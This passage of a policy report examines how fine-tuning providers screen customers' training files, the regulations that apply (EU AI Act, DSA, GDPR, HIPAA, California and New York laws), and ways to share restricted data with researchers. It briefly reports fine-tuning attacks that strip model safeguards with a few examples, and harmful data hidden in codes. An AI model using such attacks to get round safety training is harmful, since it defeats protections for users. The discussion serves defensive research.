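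The Star also reports that Amazon's Bedrock service automatically detects known abuse material, then rejects and reports it. OpenAI promises in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) to report any user who uploads such material and to ban the account. It uses a database of known images and a classifier to find new ones, and human experts review what the classifier flags. The policy covers uploads in general and doesn't mention fine-tuning files separately.

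US law also makes these checks harder to test. OpenAI points out that it is illegal to create or possess abuse material, even simulated, for testing a model. A provider therefore can't build its own set of illegal images to measure its detection rate, as it could with examples of malware or fraud.

The EU's Digital Services Act rules out any general obligation on hosting companies to monitor what they store, but it requires them to tell the authorities if they become aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A service that stores training files for customers probably counts as a hosting company. A message about suicidal thoughts would not usually trigger the reporting duty, because suicidal thoughts aren't a crime.

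### US health-privacy contracts

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to US health insurers and to most clinics and hospitals. These organisations need a business associate agreement before they let a provider handle identifiable patient records. This contract restricts what the provider may do with the records. A cloud company needs one even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key, so confidential hardware probably wouldn't remove the requirement.

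HIPAA has no specific rule on screening training files. A clinic's agreement with a provider can permit the provider to use patients' records for its own management and legal duties, and some security checks may qualify. Keeping the records to improve a commercial filter is harder to justify on those grounds. The clinic can avoid most of these limits by removing identifying details to HIPAA's standard before uploading the file.

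The helpline may fall outside HIPAA. The law generally covers care providers that exchange data electronically for purposes such as billing insurers, which a free crisis line staffed by volunteers may never do. People who message the helpline would then depend more on state law and on the helpline's own promises to protect their privacy.

### When a customer becomes a model's provider under the AI Act

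The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to meet duties such as documenting the models and publishing a summary of the training data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a model after someone fine-tunes it. The European Commission has tried to answer this in guidelines, under which a customer becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change is significant. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

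The helpline wouldn't come close. Suppose its messages average 100 tokens, training passes over them three times, and the original model learned from 15 trillion tokens. For the same model, computing power grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the helpline would use about this share of the original amount:

$$\frac{4{,}000 \times 100 \times 3}{15 \times 10^{12}} = 8 \times 10^{-8}$$

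To reach one third, it would need about four million times as much training.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, which the Commission set to support innovation. Customers that exceed it have to document only their changes and the new training data. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

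Computing power is a poor measure of danger in fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten examples, far less training than the helpline needs. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, reports seeing modest datasets quickly change what open-weight models can do. The computing-power test spares small organisations paperwork they could hardly complete, but it also exempts customers who set out to make a harmful model.

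The original developer's responsibility is less clear. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), fine-tuning by the original developer, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. In hosted fine-tuning, the developer may run the training, but on the customer's behalf. It is unclear from the guidelines whether the developer's duties then extend to the customer's version. When a service such as Tinker tunes another company's model, it may be neither the original developer nor a modifier above the threshold, and so could have none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

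### What EU rules expect of safeguards

The most direct reference to attacks through fine-tuning is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Companies that sign also accept that they will often have to match the state of the art.

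The code doesn't require a data check. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the measures the code suggests include training a model to refuse harmful requests and opening access in stages, starting with registered users. A company could presumably defend vetting, a model check or monitoring of use as its answer to fine-tuning attacks. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a tuned chatbot that reveals a caller's secrets would be outside its main focus.

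A 2026 amendment comes closer to requiring safeguards for customers' models. Since December 2, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has banned AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if they lack reasonable safeguards. Examples of safeguards in the regulation's explanatory notes include data cleaning, filters and abuse detection.

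This could matter to a service that lets customers tune an image generator on photographs of real people. A provider that had often seen customers do this to make intimate images would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee the result. However, the regulation covers a system only if it can produce the material without "significant technical modification", and it doesn't specify whether fine-tuning counts as one. A provider could argue that it does, and that the customer alone is therefore responsible. The counterargument is that fine-tuning through a hosted service takes little more than uploading a file.

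The amendment keeps the GDPR in force and adds one narrow permission. Companies may use special-category data to detect and correct certain biases in AI if other data won't work. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias has been corrected. A provider might use this permission to test whether its filter treats some groups unfairly, but not to search for harmful files, because the amendment gives providers no new right to read personal data for safety.

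### If the helpline's classifier is high-risk

The AI Act distinguishes a model from the system built around it, so an organisation that builds a system for its own use can be the system's provider without being the model's provider. The Act classifies as high-risk those systems that prioritise emergency calls or emergency patients. The helpline's classifier might fall into this category, depending on whether the helpline's service counts as emergency care.

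In that case, the helpline, as the customer, would have to examine its training data for quality and bias. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring someone to inspect the file. The European Union has postponed the rules for this kind of high-risk system to December 2, 2027.

The same rules could help the helpline get more information from its fine-tuning provider. A company that supplies a model or service for a high-risk system will have to agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will give. The helpline could ask for the provider's safety-test results and the model's known weaknesses. But the provider might instead prohibit high-risk uses in its terms, and the helpline would then have to find another service.

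### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Fine-tuning counts towards the 10²⁶ operations only if the developer does it.

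Customers of a fine-tuning service are therefore very unlikely to become frontier developers. But California defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify, so the developer's framework should address catastrophic risks from hosted fine-tuning. The law doesn't require the developer to inspect training files, test each customer's model or explain a rejection.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. State lawmakers have since amended it to follow California's approach closely, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. It has no specific rule on screening customers' training data either. Both states' laws are about catastrophes, so neither would help a customer whose file a provider had wrongly rejected.

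## Sharing restricted datasets with researchers

Almost all the public evidence on how well screening works comes from files that researchers wrote or assembled themselves, as Egler and colleagues did. An outsider who wants to know how a provider's screening treats real clinics and helplines needs those customers' data, or at least a way to test the screening on it.

### Why invented cases are not enough

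Real data contains failures that researchers had not thought to invent. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of a million conversations that people had with 25 chatbots on a free website. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of the conversations, but the team read samples and found many harmful messages it had missed. They built a test around these messages, and a newer version of the tool scored 0.36 out of 1. A small open-weight model scored 0.35 at first and 0.65 after the team fine-tuned it, mainly on about 5,000 real flagged messages with explanations written by GPT-4.

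The test was designed to be difficult for OpenAI's tool, so the 0.36 result doesn't measure the tool's general accuracy. The open-weight model's improvement is better evidence of what researchers can do with real examples.

Data from one group of people can still mislead researchers about another. The website's visitors came to probe and compare chatbots, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes their conversations as evaluation sessions with many adversarial and explicit prompts. A filter's performance on such conversations would be a poor guide to its performance on a clinic's notes.

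### Whose data it is and what could go wrong

Researchers could ask for several kinds of restricted dataset, meaning data withheld from open release because it is hazardous, private or confidential.

| Data | Who controls it | Main danger | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous datasets built by researchers | The research team | Someone trains a harmful model on it | Whether a check catches known attacks |
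| Customer files that a provider flagged | The customer, though the provider may hold a copy | Misuse, exposure of private text, and suspicion of an innocent customer | What real attacks and real false alarms look like |
| Ordinary customer files | The customer, often on behalf of other people | Exposure of private lives or trade secrets | How often a check flags harmless files |

Flagged files would be the most informative, but there seems to be no public collection of them. A provider that keeps only the screening result, as Microsoft does, would have to ask the customer for the file. Customers who had tried to train a harmful model would be unlikely to agree, so the files researchers received would mostly be false alarms.

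### Release on request

The simplest method is to give the data to anyone who asks and accepts conditions. To download LMSYS-Chat-1M, a person enters a name, email address, affiliation and country, and agrees to a licence. LMSYS, the group behind the dataset, forbids users to identify anyone in it or share the data, and can order them to delete every copy. LMSYS also replaced people's names with placeholders, and anyone who wants the original text has to fill out another form explaining how they will use it.

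This is closer to a contract than to vetting. Honest people will follow it, but LMSYS has no evident way to see what people do with a copy after they download it. The dataset includes prompts that got past the safeguards of GPT-4 and Claude, because Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe conversations for safety research.

Proposals for hazardous biological data set stricter access conditions for more dangerous data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five levels. Most data belongs to level 0 and stays open. At level 1 the host manages and logs access, at level 2 users must prove their identity, and at level 3 the host also approves each use. Level 4, for data about changes that could make a pandemic virus worse, adds advance screening. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar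 tiers for the tools.

The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors fine-tuned it on sequences from human-infecting viruses, its predictions about those viruses improved. A provider's data check would need to recognise a file of such sequences, but restricting access to these files also limits how many people can test whether the check works.

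Restricting a dataset also does little good if anyone can easily make a similar one. Bloomfield and colleagues propose controls only for newly created pathogen data, which takes money and expertise to produce. By contrast, a competent attacker could write ten examples like those of Qi and colleagues in an afternoon. When a dataset is this easy to make, providers probably gain more from testing their checks on it than attackers gain from a copy.

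Even where vetting makes sense, much of the infrastructure for it is missing. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biological questions that models should refuse, other fields already verify users through their institutions, but nobody has used this approach systematically for AI biosecurity.

### Secure research rooms

A secure research room, or trusted research environment, keeps the data in one place. Researchers run their code there and can take out only results that pass a check. Health researchers work this way through OpenSAFELY in England, the SAIL Databank's platform in the UK and a national collection of COVID-19 records in the United States. Hosts' rules typically cover the safety of five things: the people, the projects, the data, the settings and the outputs. A researcher signs an agreement, gets the project approved, sees only the necessary variables, works on a machine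 cut off from the internet, and waits for someone to check each table before taking it out.

OpenAI used a narrower version, called a data clean room, to compare users in different occupations for part of *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). A vendor compiled public information about the jobs and education of about 130,000 users. Each query needed approval from six of the co-authors and then from the data partner, which allowed only results about groups of at least 100 users. A group of 99 anaesthetists, for example, would have been merged into a broader group or left out.

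This kind of room would suit a study of false positives. Researchers could run a filter over thousands of customers' files, read some of the flagged lines under supervision, and leave with an error rate. The room would be less suitable for developing new filters, because a filter trained on private text may memorise some of it. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar researchers from taking out the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. Under a similar rule for customers' files, a team that built a better filter would be unable to give it to anyone.

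Rooms are also expensive, especially if they need enough computing power to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply. A charity or a small fine-tuning service would need similar help.

### Sending the detector to the data

Researchers can also study a dataset without access to it by submitting a detector and receiving only its scores. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the closest real example, a pilot in which METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied their own questions using about 250,000 conversations with Claude, without seeing any of them.

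They used Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar answers and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model then writes a summary of each remaining group, and another check removes summaries that contain private information. The outside researchers received the summaries and the number of conversations in each group.

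The pilot produced findings the company might not have looked for. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved people delegating tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such work themselves.

It also showed how a detector can fail when nobody can read the data. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled the model. A model told to name a problem in every conversation will name one, however minor.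 A researcher who used such a question to measure harm in customers' files would greatly overstate it.

Scores also don't show whether a detector flagged the right files. If a researcher learns only that it flagged 106 of 10,000 training files, they can't tell whether those files came from attackers or from legitimate customers such as hospitals. Someone with a right to read the files, such as the provider's reviewers or the customers, has to check a sample and report how many were flagged correctly. If the provider also wants to keep its filter secret from the researcher, they could run the test in a trusted execution environment.

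Computing is a small part of the cost. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run over 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. But Anthropic's staff reviewed every summary by hand before sharing it, and the company found the pilot slow and demanding. None of the data came from Team, Enterprise or API customers, so the pilot doesn't show whether businesses would accept the same treatment of their training files.

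### Publishing only totals

A provider can publish aggregate figures instead of giving researchers access to the data. For the main part of the ChatGPT study, software removed personal information from a sample of about 1.1 million conversations and sorted one message from each into fixed categories. The research team read none of these messages and tested the sorting on WildChat, where people could compare the software's choices with their own.

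Li, He and colleagues (2026) published even less about individual use in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, a study of services that host open-weight models. They used request logs from AI Ping, a company-run service through which customers reach many providers. They released no prompts, answers, account details or customer-specific timelines, and they scaled the request counts to hide the true volume. The study concerns models in use, but a fine-tuning provider could publish figures about its checks in the same form.

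Those figures show that the most popular model family received 32% of the displayed demand, but not how many requests that was. Li and colleagues also report how often each provider responded slowly, but they don't publish the threshold for "slow". They acknowledge that such gaps limit independent checking. Several of them work for the company whose service supplied the data. That company helps customers choose among providers, and it benefits from the finding that doing so cut the cost of one model by 37.8%. They disclose the conflict of interest, but outsiders can't check whether it affected the results without the logs. Outsiders would have the same reason to doubt a provider that published its own false positive rate without the underlying data.

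Totals can also reveal more than the publisher intended. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the report omits the "high" category for being too small, readers can work out that that category contains one conversation.

The dispute over deliberate attacks is sharper. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on real public chats mixed with invented medical ones. An attacker who planted their own conversations and knew someone's age, sex and one symptom could learn the person's illness from the summaries in up to 65% of cases, compared with 22% without the attack. The success rate fell as the number of chats grew.

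Anthropic had hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the pilot's data, and in two weeks they failed to identify any user. Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but impractical, because the attacker wouldn't know a study's dates or questions in advance and the conversations would have to be selected by random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design beforehand. Neither side has tested the attack on the live system. Anthropic's argument is strong for a pilot with three trusted partners, but it weakens as more people know about each study before it runs.

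### What a private count can hide

Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit in place of a judgement about what attackers will find practical. The publisher adds random noise to a result, so that the result would be nearly as likely without any one customer's data. A procedure *M* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one customer's data, and any set of possible results *S*,

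$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, a customer's presence can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

To publish a count, the provider can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. Its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

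where Δ is the most that one customer can change the count. If the provider counts each customer once, Δ is 1, and with ε = 1 the standard deviation is about 1.4. A true count of 3 then has a 14% chance of coming out more than 2 too high or too low. The same noise makes no practical difference to a count of 3,000.

If the provider counts records instead, and one customer may supply 1,000 of them, protecting that customer requires noise 1,000 times larger, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. A count of 3,000 then has the same relative error as the count of 3 had before, and a count of 3 is too small to detect.

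This matters a great deal for harmful fine-tuning, which is presumably rare. If each of the 10 harmful jobs in the earlier example came from a different customer, the provider could publish that total with noise of 1.4 and readers would still learn roughly how common attacks are. But researchers would want to know which methods the attackers used. If the ten jobs were spread over eight methods, most methods would have only one or two, and the noise would be about as large as the counts. A minimum group size of 100 customers would suppress even the total. Anthropic plans to raise its own minimums substantially, which would protect users better but hide more rare misuse.

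The provider could count at most ten records per customer, which would reduce the noise to about 14 but understate the largest attacks. It also has to limit how many questions researchers ask. If it wants a total ε of 1 and they ask ten questions about the same customers, it can give each question an ε of only 0.1, which makes the noise on each answer ten times larger.

Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy for Clio because it is hard to apply to written summaries. Annamalai and colleagues think formal guarantees can stop attacks like theirs, but point out that the loss of accuracy often affects outliers and small groups most, and that ε is hard to choose. Even a perfectly accurate count would give detector developers no examples to learn from.

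### Synthetic copies

A synthetic copy consists of invented records that resemble the real ones. Researchers already use invented conversations when real ones would be too sensitive. Tamkin and colleagues tested their tool, Clio, on 19,476 invented conversations because they knew the topic of each and could measure Clio's accuracy. It sorted 94% correctly. Annamalai and colleagues used invented medical chats for ethical reasons. They found that the invented chats closely resembled real ones, but still listed a test on real chats as future work. Li and colleagues suggest releasing an artificial request log so that others can run their software without seeing customers' traffic.

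Each of these uses needs data of the right general shape, but testing how a filter treats real people also requires the odd details, which generators tend to lose. If the helpline had a model write 4,000 imitation messages, most would probably read like typical messages, and too few would be the ambiguous kind that confuse filters. A model that copied the odd messages more faithfully would be more likely to repeat something a caller had actually written. The helpline could reduce this risk by adding differential privacy to the training, but the model would then imitate unusual messages less accurately, with less effect on typical ones.

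Synthetic copies are therefore most useful as a first step. Researchers can debug their software on them, then submit the finished version to be run on the real data. In Anthropic's pilot, synthetic copies might have worked better for debugging than WildChat did, if they resembled Claude's traffic.

### Exchange between companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

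A provider can share a description of an attack much more easily than the customer's file used in it, which the provider may have promised not to pass on. If one provider found attackers hiding harmful examples in a particular code, it could describe the code so that other providers could write their own test files. It could also share fingerprints of known harmful files, though an attacker could defeat an exact match by changing one character.

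Sharing customers' names would be more dangerous. If a provider wrongly flagged the helpline and passed its name on, several companies might refuse to serve it, and the helpline would have no way to find out why. An exchange between companies also doesn't help independent researchers unless the members publish what they find, and a fine-tuning service outside the group may never receive the warning.

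### Who decides

Anthropic chose its three partners for their expertise, but also because it already had relationships with them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot. That is a reasonable way to start, but as a permanent rule it would favour researchers the company already knows and trusts.

Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the partners' work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and information that could help people break its rules, and the partners could publish findings that embarrassed it. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's monitoring and published the weaknesses it found, and the two have continued to work together. There is no sign that Anthropic stops working with its critics, but it chose all three partners, so their experience doesn't show how it would treat a hostile applicant.

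Anthropic also had the final say over what data to share. It altered or removed less than 5% of the material in each study and told the researchers why. It shared most of the evidence of misuse but withheld groups that described how users had got around its safeguards. Publishing those groups could help attackers, but they are also the data that researchers studying screening failures most need. Letting researchers view them in a secure room would have been better than publishing or removing them.

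Providers could decide which researchers get access, since they answer to customers if the data leaks and know which details would help an attacker. But they would then be judging requests to investigate themselves. Government committees may not be fair either. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. They also report complaints from scientists that some refusals seemed arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured lines of study.

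One proposal for pathogen data is to have an independent board write clear rules, with a guaranteed timeline for decisions and appeals to a neutral body that neither opposes scientists nor funds them. The same design would work for customers' files if customers also had the right to refuse. The criteria could cover an applicant's competence, security and funding, and whether the research question needs this data, but should exclude whether the applicant has criticised the provider. A provider could still object that a particular release would expose a weakness in its filter, but someone else would decide whether the objection was sound.

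### Consent

The people whose data is shared rarely take part in these decisions. Visitors to the LMSYS site agreed to the release of their conversations by accepting its terms of use, which many of them may not have read. *WildChat* offered free access to ChatGPT and asked users to opt in to the collection of their chats, which is a clearer form of consent. OpenAI excluded users who had opted out of model training from the sample of messages in its study. Anthropic tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that it may share aggregate findings with outsiders.

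All of these arrangements concern people who typed into a chatbot themselves. Fine-tuning files often contain data about people who did not, and the helpline can't consent for its callers just because it holds their messages.

European privacy law is more lenient about research than about improving a commercial filter. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collection if suitable safeguards are in place. The helpline would still need an exception that allows it to use health data, and the research exception depends on EU or national law. Even where research without consent is lawful, a helpline that depends on callers' trust might want to ask future callers for consent once the crisis has passed, and leave out anyone who doesn't answer. The sample would then underrepresent the people who were in the greatest danger, since some of them would never reply.

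### Researchers' rights under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act legally entitles vetted researchers to obtain non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, so they don't have to depend on a company's goodwill. A national regulator decides who qualifies. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The criteria don't let a company exclude critics, but it can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness.

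The law now covers one major AI service. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and that the service must comply by January 2027. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), ChatGPT's search feature had reached 120.4 million users by October 2025, and the legal question was whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins to supervise the service.

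The right almost certainly doesn't apply to fine-tuning services. A service that trains models on customers' files isn't a search engine, and it isn't an online platform under the law because it doesn't spread those files to the public. It also has far too few users, since the threshold is in the tens of millions and OpenAI counted its fine-tuning customers in thousands of organisations.

Researchers may also be able to get data indirectly, through the customer. The Commission also designated Reddit and Roblox on August 31. If either company had a moderation model trained on its users' posts, a vetted researcher studying systemic risks could ask that company for data about the model, no matter who did the training. The helpline and the clinic will never be large enough to be designated, so access to files like theirs will remain voluntary.

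### What the helpline could share

Suppose a university team has built a filter to separate cries for help from encouragement to self-harm. The team could send the filter to the helpline, which would run it on its own computer. Say the filter labels 300 of the 4,000 messages as encouragement. Two counsellors, who are already allowed to read the messages, each check all 300, which takes them five hours each at a minute per message. They find that 290 are cries for help and 10 encourage self-harm.

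The helpline could then publish the two numbers with noise that protects each sender. If no one sent more than 20 messages, Δ is 20, and with ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 28. The team would still learn that its filter had mislabelled roughly 290 messages, and providers' filters are likely to raise the same kind of false alarm on this file. But the noise would hide the other number, 10, because it is well below the standard deviation.

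A researcher would have to read those 10 to learn from them. The helpline could let a researcher read them on site, with names and places masked, a counsellor in the room, and no copies allowed. Or a counsellor could write new messages that mislead the filter in the same way but describe nobody real. These would be safer to share, but the researcher would be relying on the counsellor to notice which details had misled the filter.
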